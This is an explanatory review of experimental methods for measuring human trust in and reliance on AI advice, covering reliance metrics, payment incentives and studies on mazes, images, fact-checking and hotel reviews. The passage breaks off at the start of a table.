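# How task framing, stakes and incentives change measured trust and reliance in human-AI experiments

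## How experiments measure trust, reliance and performance

Researchers mostly use experiments to study how people use advice from artificial intelligence (AI). Participants make a series of decisions, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or what an apartment is worth, and an AI system offers a recommendation on each one. The researchers record whether people follow the recommendations, whether their answers improve, and what they think of the system. In medicine, lending and criminal justice, an AI often advises a person who makes the final decision, and researchers worry that this person will accept the AI's mistakes or reject its good advice.

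Experiments that raise the stakes sometimes produce opposite results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) paid people more for right answers to a maze puzzle, and people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) offered a larger bonus for diagnosing an invented illness and described the illness as life-threatening, and people accepted more of the AI's wrong recommendations. Both experiments made a right answer seem more important, but they differed in the task, the pay rules and what participants had read beforehand. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

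How participants are paid can by itself greatly change how much they appear to rely on AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) had 180 people identify objects in distorted photographs with an AI's help. The AI's suggestions and the maximum performance pay, £1.80, were the same for everyone. Participants who earned 6 pence for any correct answer accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the picture themselves in 50.5 percent of cases. Those who earned 3 pence for a correct answer, and another 3 pence if they had worked it out on their own, did so in 13.0 percent.

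### A typical study

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran an experiment close to the standard pattern. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged 16 more without feedback. For each review, the participant gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's verdict, then could change both. One group also saw the words that most influenced the AI's verdict highlighted. At the end, everyone rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Participants earned €5.83 plus 12 cents for every correct decision.

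Experimenters choose how accurate the AI's advice is in such a study. In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, the AI classified 86 percent of reviews correctly in testing, but the researchers picked 16 reviews of which it had classified only eight correctly. They needed enough wrong advice to see how people respond to it. Participants did not know how accurate the AI was, and a person who followed every recommendation would have scored 50 percent, the same as expected from random guessing.

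In a two-step design, participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. This is also called a judge-advisor design because the participant acts as judge and the AI as advisor. In a one-step design, participants see the task and the advice together and answer once. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used the two-step design and four used the one-step design, with some using both. The review selected studies that measured how well people tell good advice from bad, and several of those measures need a first answer, so the two-step design is probably less common in the field at large. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested lay people, and the average study had about 309 participants.

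In a one-step design, the experimenter doesn't know what participants would have answered alone, so a participant who agrees with the AI may have followed it or may have thought so anyway. A two-step design shows whether participants changed their minds, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions involve no separate first judgment, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. The choice of design can therefore change how much reliance an experiment records.

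### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

In this field, trust means a person's attitude towards the AI system, roughly the expectation that it will help when the outcome is uncertain and something could go wrong. Experimenters usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely how far a person's decisions follow the system's advice. A person can easily have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank advisor but decides that the advice is still the best option.

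Questionnaire measures of trust are weak evidence of how people will act on advice, and an experiment can change one without changing the other. In one study, participants who saw highlighted words switched to correct advice more often than the others (38.9 percent of the time against 29.6 percent, a difference of borderline statistical significance), but average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores correlated with how often they followed the AI (r = 0.425), but the correlation accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

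For tasks with right and wrong answers, performance normally means accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. It needs to be compared with people's accuracy on the same task without the AI. In Schemmer and colleagues' control group, accuracy was 55.5 percent before the AI's advice and 53.9 percent after it. Researchers also compare final accuracy with the AI's accuracy alone, since a person adds nothing to accuracy unless the pair beats the AI.

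### Twenty cases, judged by two people

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. For two-step designs Schemmer and colleagues proposed a sharper pair of measures, which use only the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right:

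$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases first wrong, AI right, final answer right}}{\text{all cases first wrong, AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases first right, AI wrong, final answer right}}{\text{all cases first right, AI wrong}}$$

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A person who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while a person who never changes an answer has the reverse.

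In an invented example, Anna and Ben each judge 20 reviews as genuine or fake. They give the same first answers, 12 of which are right, and then see the same advice, which is right on 14 reviews. They differ only in how they respond to the advice.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Anna's final answer right | Ben's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 5 | 2 |
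| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **14** | **14** |

From these counts every measure follows by division.

| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 12/20 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Final accuracy | 14/20 = 70% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 18/20 = 90% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Overreliance (final answer wrong, out of all wrong advice) | 5/6 = 83% | 2/6 = 33% |
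| Underreliance (final answer wrong, out of all right advice) | 1/14 = 7% | 4/14 = 29% |
| RAIR | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| RSR | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

Anna and Ben both gained ten points of accuracy from the advice, and both were exactly as accurate as the AI alone. Yet Anna accepted nearly all of the AI's advice, including its mistakes, while Ben never abandoned a right answer because of the AI but rejected most of the advice that would have corrected his mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues argue more generally that if the AI is accurate enough that following more of its advice raises accuracy, an accuracy score can't show whether an intervention improved people's judgment of advice or merely made them follow more of it.

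The experimenter picks the AI's error rate, and that choice also affects whether Anna or Ben looks better. A study in which half the advice is wrong favours people who are sceptical of it, such as Ben. Suppose both keep the same RAIR and RSR and again get 12 first answers right, but the advice is right on only ten of the 20 reviews, including six of the 12 that each answered correctly at first. Anna would then finish with about 11 correct answers and Ben with about 13. If the advice were right on 18 reviews, including 11 of those 12, Anna would have about 17 and Ben about 14.

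Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. The table uses the broad version, as Johnson did, which is the share of all cases with wrong advice that end in a wrong final answer. This is the only version that a one-step design permits. It includes the two reviews on which Anna and the AI were both wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out, because advice that only confirms an answer cannot be shown to have caused it. By their definition Anna overrelied in three cases out of four, or 75 percent, which equals 1 minus her RSR. A third formula, listed by Raees and Papangelis, divides the same three cases by all ten initial disagreements and gives 30 percent. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as 83, 75 or 30 percent overreliance, and figures from different papers are comparable only if their denominators match.

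One weakness of RAIR and RSR is that a participant's score can depend on only a few decisions. Anna's RSR is based on four reviews, so a single decision changes it by 25 percentage points. A participant who is never right where the AI is wrong has no RSR. Individual scores are therefore unreliable, although averaging over a hundred people smooths out much of this variation.

### Weight of advice

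When the answer is a number, "switching" is too crude, because people often move part of the way. The usual measure is then the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a participant first values an apartment at $800,000, the AI estimates $1,000,000, and the participant settles on $850,000. She has moved $50,000 of the possible $200,000, so her weight on the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she averaged the two estimates, and 1 that she adopted the AI's estimate.

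*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports experiments on apartment prices, explains why a person's final estimate alone doesn't show how much they relied on the AI. Two people could both end at $985,000, close to the AI's $1 million. One began at $700,000 and moved 95% of the way to the AI's price, which gives a weight of 0.95. The other was already at $980,000 before she saw the AI's price, and her weight is 0.25 because she moved only a quarter of the remaining distance.

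The ratio can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and it is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. If the advice is $1,000,000, a participant who starts at $800,000 and drops to $750,000 after seeing it scores −0.25 under the formula above, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) uses. The 2018 apartment experiments used absolute values, so the same move away from the advice scores +0.25. A participant who starts at $990,000 and ends at $1,030,000 scores 4.

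Researchers therefore trim their data. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) limited all values to the range from 0 to 1 and dropped rounds in which the first estimate was within five units of the advice. The averages were 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, with no statistically significant difference among them. Using other minimum gaps, from anything above zero up to ten units, changed none of these averages by more than 0.02. The choice of gap could matter more in experiments where many first estimates are close to the advice.

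Weight of advice measures how far people shift their estimates toward the AI's advice, regardless of its quality. A high value is desirable only if the AI's price estimates are accurate, and checking this requires comparing them with the true prices.

### What experimenters vary

Experiments on stakes and framing change four different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

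One is the size of the pay. There is a simple argument that more money should reduce overreliance, and Holstein and colleagues set it out formally. Let a right answer earn γ and a wrong one cost β, and let working the problem out cost λ in time and effort. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person, working alone, with probability P_H, then accepting the advice pays whenever

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

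The last term is how much less accurate than the person the AI can be and still be worth relying on. If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and the effort of solving feels like losing 1 penny (an invented figure), the term is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. A person who would be right 75 percent of the time then does best to accept an AI that is right 60 percent of the time. At 60 pence per answer the term falls to under 2 points, and she should do the work herself. On this account, overreliance can be a sensible response to low pay, and higher pay should reduce it. The result of Vasconcelos and colleagues fits this prediction, but Johnson's does not. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) found that small accuracy bonuses did not change crowd workers' behaviour, even when the researchers raised the amounts after a pilot study with the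 same outcome. The formula assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are.

Experiments also differ in the form of pay, the rule that turns performance into money. A gain scheme adds money for right answers, and a loss scheme takes it away for wrong ones. A threshold scheme pays the full bonus only to participants who reach a set level of accuracy, and a tournament pays participants according to their rank. It is hard to change the form of pay without also changing the amount at stake. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid 50 cents for each correct judgment in their baseline condition, and in another condition also took away 80 cents for each wrong one. The penalty introduced a loss, but it also widened the gap between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30.

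Holstein and colleagues avoided part of this problem by fixing the maximum. Their third group earned 3 pence per correct answer plus 6 pence for solving a picture unaided, but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low. That group accepted the AI's suggestion outright in 19.9 percent of cases. Accuracy barely changed, at 64.3 percent under the ordinary rule, 63.2 percent with the bonus on every picture and 65.3 percent with the targeted bonus. They report both differences as statistically significant, but each is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be far too small to detect in groups of 60 people. The reported test values are about ten times what groups of that size would give, so the analysis seems to have counted participants' weights as additional evidence. The fall in acceptance is more than one standard deviation in both bonus groups and does not depend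 on such choices in the analysis.

The fall is hard to interpret because the pay rule changed both what people did and what the measure picked up. The experiment measured reliance as the share of pictures on which a participant pressed the button to accept the AI's answer, but many who pressed the other button then entered that answer anyway. The rate of such answers was 45.4 percent with the bonus on every picture and 17.3 percent under the ordinary rule. Some of these people probably looked at the picture and agreed with the AI. Others were collecting the bonus, and one participant explained that even when the recommendation was correct, they should "solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus".

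Experimenters can also keep payment the same and change the described consequences of a decision. Johnson's participants read either that the illness was mild and its treatment low-risk or that it was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, though the bonus also differed between these conditions. Finally, experimenters can change the wording used for the AI, the task or the question. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* labelled advice as coming from either an AI or a human. Participants responded more strongly to the AI label on three tasks (art, cities and census data) and to the human label on the fourth, detecting sarcasm.

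### What crowd workers have at stake

Most participants in these studies are crowd workers, people who do short online jobs for money. Haduong and Smith acknowledge that a wrong verdict on a hotel review has no personal effect on the participant, so any pressure to do well has to come from outside. In their experiment, it came from pay and time limits. The same holds for a life-threatening illness in an invented creature, since participants know or can easily guess that no patient exists. A grave story may still make people more careful, more anxious, or more inclined to do what they think the researcher wants. But a study that changes only the story measures the response to a description, because a wrong answer has no consequences for anyone.

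Workers stand to gain or lose their payment, their time and, to some extent, a good record on the platform (Haduong and Smith admitted only workers with a 95 percent approval rate). In many designs, most of the payment is guaranteed. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants €5.83 plus a bonus of €1.92 for getting all 16 reviews right. Someone who guessed at random could expect a bonus of €0.96, and a worker who rushed through could make up the difference by starting the next job sooner. Holstein and colleagues made a larger share of the pay depend on performance, with £1 guaranteed and an average of £0.81 earned through performance. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) examines how studies of this kind choose their payments.

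Trust by definition involves exposure to some risk, so experiments in which participants risk nothing may not measure trust at all. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that participants must have something to lose, and recommends putting a bonus at risk on top of a secure base payment. It also warns against reading the result as evidence that people would trust the same system when the stakes are high. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* goes further, suggesting that if accuracy bonuses keep failing to change behaviour, they may be a poor stand-in for the consequences of real decisions. Whether a doctor or a loan officer would respond in the same way as participants paid a few pence per answer is a separate empirical question, and a larger bonus only slightly narrows the gap between the experiment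 and real decisions.

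## Maze puzzles: when a bonus makes it worth checking the AI

Many researchers have attributed overreliance to habits of mind, such as a tendency to stick with the first answer one sees. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people instead choose, usually without conscious calculation, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. Checking may catch a mistake, but accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort. On this view, overreliance should fall when checking becomes easier and when a right answer pays more.

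### What a check is worth

The simplest version of the account needs three quantities. Let q be the probability that the AI is wrong, b the bonus for a right answer, and c the cost of checking, with time and effort converted into money. Suppose also that anyone who checks finds every error and corrects it. A person who accepts the AI's answer is right with probability 1 − q, and so expects to earn (1 − q)b. A person who checks is always right and earns b, but bears the cost c. Checking pays when

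$$b - c > (1 - q)\,b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q\,b > c$$

A check only changes the answer when the AI is wrong, so on average it is worth the bonus times the chance of an error. This is the formula from Holstein and colleagues for the case where the person working alone is always right and a wrong answer carries no penalty.

In most of the maze experiments the AI was wrong one time in five, so checking its answer was worth a fifth of the bonus. That is 0.2 cents for a $0.01 bonus and 10 cents for a $0.50 bonus. Participants' time can be roughly valued at the base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, 0.2 cents covers about half a second of checking and 10 cents covers 30 seconds. Someone who cared only about money would accept the AI's answer when the bonus was one cent, and would check any maze that took less than 30 seconds when it was 50 cents.

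### Making the check easier

Participants had to work out which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80 percent of the mazes, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in a pilot study. Mazes suited the experiment because they need no expertise and the researchers could make them harder by enlarging them. Someone guessing at random would agree with 25 percent of the AI's wrong suggestions.

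The five experiments had 731 participants. The first three varied the effort involved, with flat pay and no bonus. When the AI gave only its answer, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Drawing the AI's proposed path on the maze reduced overreliance on hard mazes (50 by 50) but had no clear effect on the smaller ones. When the same path was written out in words ("left, up, right"), people were about as likely to accept a wrong suggestion as when they got no explanation.

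When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In one version, the line turned blue from that point on, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small and the experiment exploratory, but the result is hard to explain if b in the formula counts only money. In that case, b would be zero without a bonus, and nobody should spend any effort on checking. It must therefore include other rewards, and a few participants said they enjoyed the mazes. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos describes money as a stand-in for such benefits.

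The last experiment tried to estimate the cost of effort in money. Its 76 participants chose repeatedly between doing a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's answer and doing one for fewer credits with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which a person would accept either option. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more for a drawn path than for written directions, or roughly 2 cents a maze. That figure is only a rough guide to c, because a clearer explanation also improves the chance of a right answer, and people may have been paying for that too.

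### One cent or fifty

The fourth experiment tested the effect of money. Each of its 114 participants did 16 hard mazes, four of them with wrong AI suggestions. The bonus was $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order, so participants could earn up to 8 cents in the low-bonus half and $4 in the high-bonus half. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and the other half also saw its path drawn on the maze.

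People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 1.46. They do not state the unit, but it is almost certainly log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. It cannot be percentage points, because the same kind of analysis in their third experiment produced an interval reaching 154, and two percentages cannot differ by more than 100.

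A log-odds difference of 0.93 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at 50 cents (interval 1.5 to 4.3). The paper charts the underlying rates without printing the numbers. At that ratio, a person who accepted 60 percent of wrong suggestions at one cent would accept about 37 percent at 50 cents, and a person who started at 20 percent would drop to about 9 percent.

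That is a substantial effect, but the design probably enlarged it. Every participant saw both bonuses, because the researchers expected people to judge a sum of money against a reference point. Someone who knows that other mazes pay 50 cents may well put less effort into those that pay one cent. The experiment had no group without a bonus and no groups that saw only one amount, so the difference could come from extra effort at 50 cents, reduced effort at one cent, or both. I expect a smaller effect in a study that offers each participant only one bonus amount.

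In the same experiment, showing people the AI's path had a much larger effect than increasing the bonus fifty-fold. The drawn path let people see where the AI had gone through a wall. People who saw only the AI's answer had about 12 times the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion as people who also saw the path (a log-odds estimate of 2.47, with an interval from 1.72 to 3.36).

Vasconcelos and colleagues had also tried another task before mazes. They registered two experiments with similar hypotheses, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped both early because the effects looked small, and did not report the results. They think the long passages were not really harder because people could skim for key words. In one of these studies, at least 17 of the 57 people who had long passages and no AI explanation described doing so. This is plausible, but the evidence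 for their overall account still comes from a task they chose after another had failed to show the effect. In pilot studies, they also found that small changes to the screen, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, affected the results.

### Why an explanation can look useless

Many experiments have found that explaining an AI's answer does not reduce overreliance. The cost-benefit account offers a reason why such a result may say little about the explanation itself. Suppose that checking costs 8 cents' worth of effort without an explanation and 3 cents' worth with one, and that the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time. (The costs are invented.)

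| Bonus | Value of a check | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 0.2 cents | Accept | Accept |
| $0.25 | 5 cents | Accept | Check |
| $0.50 | 10 cents | Check | Check |

The explanation changes behaviour only in the middle row. At one cent nobody checks, so a researcher would find no effect even though the explanation cuts the work of checking by more than half. At 50 cents everybody checks even without it. Real participants differ in how much they mind the effort, so the change would be gradual, but a study with very low pay could still miss a useful explanation.

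Vasconcelos and colleagues put more weight on a different reason, that many of the explanations in earlier studies took as much work to check as the task itself. Reading an AI's argument about a passage, for example, may take as much effort as reading the passage. In their own experiments, the drawn path reduced overreliance on hard mazes even with no bonus, so low pay does not always hide the benefit of an explanation. A direct test would compare the path's effect at different bonus levels. Their fourth experiment had the data for this, but they analysed the bonus and the path separately. Low pay remains a possible cause of the disappointing results for explanations, and researchers could test this by repeating one of the earlier studies at several levels of pay.

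### A bonus for working alone

Larger bonuses cost money, so Holstein and colleagues asked whether the same budget would do more if part of it rewarded independent work. To the reward γ, penalty β and effort cost λ in their formula, they added a bonus θ for a right answer that the person reaches alone. Accepting the AI's answer is then the better choice when

$$P_{AI}\,\gamma - (1 - P_{AI})\,\beta \;\ge\; P_H(\gamma + \theta) - (1 - P_H)\,\beta - \lambda$$

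which rearranges to

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H + \frac{\theta P_H - \lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

If θ equals λ/P_H, the fraction is zero and people do best to follow the AI if and only if it is more accurate than they are. With a smaller bonus, they should sometimes accept a less accurate AI, and with a larger bonus, they should sometimes reject a more accurate one.

It is easy to set the bonus so high that it biases people against the AI. For example, suppose a person is right half the time alone, and solving a picture feels to her like losing 1 penny. If any right answer earns 6 pence, she should accept an AI up to 17 percentage points less accurate than herself. A bonus of 2 pence would remove this bias towards the AI. The scheme with a bonus on every picture instead split the 6 pence evenly between a payment for any right answer and a bonus for getting it right alone. Under that scheme, she should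 work alone unless the AI is at least 17 points more accurate than her.

The experiment Holstein and colleagues report used 30 distorted photographs, and the AI was right on half of them. The AI did better than people on ten pictures, people did better on another ten (the AI was wrong on these), and the two were about equally good on the rest.

| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
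|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's suggestion** | | | |
| Pictures that favoured the AI | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| About equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Pictures that favoured people | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| **Right answers** | | | |
| Pictures that favoured the AI | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| About equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Pictures that favoured people | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

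Overreliance, meaning acceptance of the AI's wrong suggestions, fell much less than the overall acceptance rates suggest. On the pictures that favoured people, participants on ordinary pay already rejected most of the wrong suggestions, and the bonuses lowered acceptance by only seven to nine percentage points. Acceptance fell most, from 73.4 to 29.7 percent, on pictures where participants should have accepted the suggestion. The most encouraging result is that accuracy rose from 49.9 to 57.3 percent when the bonus applied only where the AI was unsure. However, that rise is only a quarter of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

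The overall acceptance rates also exaggerate the fall. With a bonus on every picture, the overall rate was 13.0 percent, lower than the rate for any of the three kinds of picture. This can happen because the analysis gave the most weight to participants who almost always or almost never accepted. Before the researchers trimmed the extreme weights, a person who accepted one suggestion out of 30 counted nearly eight times as much as one who accepted half. A simple average of the three kinds of picture gives acceptance rates of about 48 percent on ordinary pay, 21 percent with the bonus on every picture and 33 percent with the targeted bonus. By this measure, both bonuses still clearly reduced acceptance, but by less than in the overall rates.

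The scheme with a bonus on every picture also had a loophole. The researchers set the amounts so that two strategies would earn the same. Someone who accepted all 30 suggestions would be right on 15 and earn 45 pence. Someone who solved the pictures alone, at an assumed 20 seconds each, would finish 15 in the five minutes allowed, get about half right and also earn 45 pence. But a participant who chose to work alone, copied the AI's answer every time and finished all 30 pictures in time would earn 90 pence without solving anything.

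Such copying seems to have been common. People with a bonus on every picture chose to solve most of them alone, yet they finished 26.9 on average, slightly more than the 25.4 that people on ordinary pay finished. If each picture took 20 seconds to solve, as the researchers had assumed, they could have solved only 15. Either solving was much faster than that or many people were copying.

Copying pays less when the bonus applies only to pictures on which the AI is unsure, since its answers to those are usually wrong. After participants chose to work alone, their answers matched the AI's 31.8 percent of the time under this scheme, compared with 45.4 percent when every picture carried a bonus. People under the targeted scheme also completed fewer pictures (23.6) and found the work more mentally demanding than people on ordinary pay. They accepted 10.1 percent of the AI's suggestions on pictures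 with a bonus and 45.2 percent on pictures without one. Holstein and colleagues attribute this gap to the bonus, but participants could also see that the AI was unsure of the bonus pictures, which is a good reason to reject its suggestions regardless of pay.

### When trying harder does not help

The inequality q·b > c assumes that people find the error if they look for it. In a maze this is nearly true, because a path through a wall is plainly wrong. In other tasks a careful person may miss the error or talk herself out of a right answer. If a check corrects a wrong answer with probability d and spoils a right one with probability f, checking pays when

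$$b\,\bigl[\,q\,d - (1 - q)\,f\,\bigr] > c$$

Suppose again that the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, and that checking corrects 30 percent of its errors and spoils 10 percent of its right answers. Checking then corrects 6 percent of all answers and spoils 8 percent, so the bracket is negative and checking lowers a person's expected earnings. No bonus can make checking worthwhile, and a large bonus gives even someone who enjoys the puzzle a reason to accept the AI's answer. More effort does not always reduce overreliance. In Johnson's experiment with an invented illness, effort and overreliance rose together.

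A bonus did not reduce overreliance in fact-checking, which is a harder case than mazes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Some worked alone with a web browser, and others also saw a fact-checking AI's findings. In some groups, workers who rated at least six sentences and got 80 percent of them right earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate. The results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checking AI had low confidence.

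For people working alone, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 percent on the sentences the AI got wrong, a result on the edge of statistical significance. It did not help people who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning. Their accuracy on the same sentences was roughly 40 percent with or without the bonus, based on estimates converted back into percentages. Extra effort seems to have helped people look for evidence, but not recognize that an argument they had been shown was wrong. When Jain and colleagues showed people only the AI's search results and quotations, they found no overreliance at either level of pay.

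The bonus may also have been too hard to win. A worker who is right 70 percent of the time and rates 14 sentences, about the average for an hour, has a 16 percent chance of reaching the 80 percent mark. If harder work raised her accuracy to 75 percent, her chance would still be only 28 percent. In the maze experiment, by contrast, every additional right answer earned money. The groups with AI help and a bonus also took part a week later than the groups they were compared with. The study is therefore weak evidence that money has no effect on overreliance in fact-checking, but it shows that the maze result does not automatically carry over to other tasks.

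People also have to judge whether their check has succeeded. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 88 percent of those who had used ChatGPT on one problem believed its answer was right, but only 71 percent said they could prove it. These figures are self-reports from about 20 people, so the size of the gap is imprecise.

Most tasks also allow partial checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models deeper checks as taking more effort, since a quick look catches the obvious errors but finding the rest requires redoing the work or asking an expert. A modest bonus might therefore prompt only a quick look, which would catch a path that turns blue at a wall but not a subtle factual mistake.

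### What people believe about the AI, and how rarely it fails

Behaviour depends on the error rate (q) that people expect. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and gave feedback only during training. If a participant believed that the AI fails one time in 50, a 50-cent bonus would make a check worth only 1 cent to her, although its true value was at least ten times that.

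*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how expectations affect checking, with every quantity controlled by the experimenter. The checker was an AI model, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The model reviewed drafts written by another AI and was told to count each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Nine look-ups covered a whole draft, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile when more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error. When the true rate was 30 percent but the model was told it was 3 percent, it made about seven fewer look-ups per draft than when it had the true rate. Human participants may respond less sharply, but an experimenter who varies the bonus without asking what error rate people expect cannot tell whether a weak response is due to the bonus or to their confidence in the AI.

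A more accurate AI also requires a larger bonus to make checking worthwhile. The inequality can be rewritten as b > c/q. If a check takes 10 cents' worth of effort, the bonus must exceed 50 cents when the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, and $10 when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/q. More elaborate rules may slow the growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed still rises without limit as errors become rarer. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania business school's Knowledge at Wharton, notes that a company might prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps employees alert.

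Yin and colleagues suggest that employers plant some wrong AI answers and pay workers a bonus for each one they correct. As long as workers cannot tell which errors are planted, the reward for checking depends on how many the employer plants, regardless of how accurate the AI is on the other tasks.

Laboratory studies that deliberately include extra wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews, resemble this arrangement. If participants notice the errors, checking will look unusually profitable to them. A bonus that persuades people to check when half the advice is wrong would have to be 50 times as large to give them the same incentive to check an AI that is wrong 1% of the time.

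## Fake hotel reviews: two versions of one study with opposite conclusions

Haduong and Smith also used hotel reviews on which half the AI's advice was wrong. They studied how people use advice under performance pressure, the pressure to do well when a result matters to them personally. In October 2024 they posted *Raising the Stakes: Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*. (Johnson's paper on an invented illness, whose title also begins "Raising the Stakes", is a separate study.) In early 2025 they replaced their paper with a version that had a new experiment and a neutral title. They now concluded that money had a small and mostly negative effect on how well people used the advice, and that a time limit had a larger effect. Haduong's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, reports only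 the new experiment.

The two versions differ less in their results than in their conclusions. In both, some people paid by performance had a lower RSR, which means they more often gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it. The 2024 paper also found an improvement in RAIR, but the statistical evidence for it is weak.

### The two designs

Both versions used a two-step design. Participants did not know how accurate the AI was and got no feedback on the reviews that counted.

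| | 2024 version, first experiment | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 85, from Amazon Mechanical Turk | 302, from Prolific |
| Reviews | 16, of 250–600 words | 24, of 45–120 words |
| Comparison pay | Fixed | $0.50 per right answer |
| Pressure from money | $2 minus $0.80 per error on eight reviews, $1 minus $0.10 per error on the other eight | $0.50 per right answer, minus $0.80 per wrong one |
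| Pressure from time | None | $0.50 only for a right answer within 30 seconds |
| Who had which pay rule | One group had fixed pay, another had both bonuses | Everyone had all three rules, for eight reviews each |
| Explanation of the AI's verdict | None | None, highlighted words or written reasons, in separate groups |
| Practice | Two reviews without AI advice | Two reviews with advice and feedback, one where the AI was wrong |

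The 2024 paper reports recruiting 161 people, but this equals the 85 people analyzed in the first experiment plus 76 in a second experiment. Haduong and Smith rejected about three quarters of all submissions, for reasons such as a failed attention check or survey answers written with AI. Rejecting so many can distort a comparison between pay rules if different kinds of people pass the checks under each rule.

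Many of the remaining participants probably did not read the reviews in full. The reviews in the 2024 version averaged 417 words, so reading all 18, including two for practice, would take about 31 minutes at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. The whole study, including the questionnaires, took about 30 minutes.

### A $2 bonus that was usually gone

In the 2024 version, participants paid for performance started the high-stakes block with a possible bonus of $2. The first error reduced it to $1.20, the second to 40 cents, and the third to zero, so further errors cost nothing. In the low-stakes block, someone who got all eight reviews wrong still kept 20 cents.

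Participants were right only about half the time. Someone with an even chance of judging each of eight reviews correctly has an 86 percent chance of making at least three errors. The table shows what each bonus was worth at different levels of accuracy, assuming errors are independent.

| Chance of being right on each review | Chance of losing the whole $2 | Expected bonus, high / low stakes | Value of one more right answer, high / low stakes |
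|---|---|---|---|
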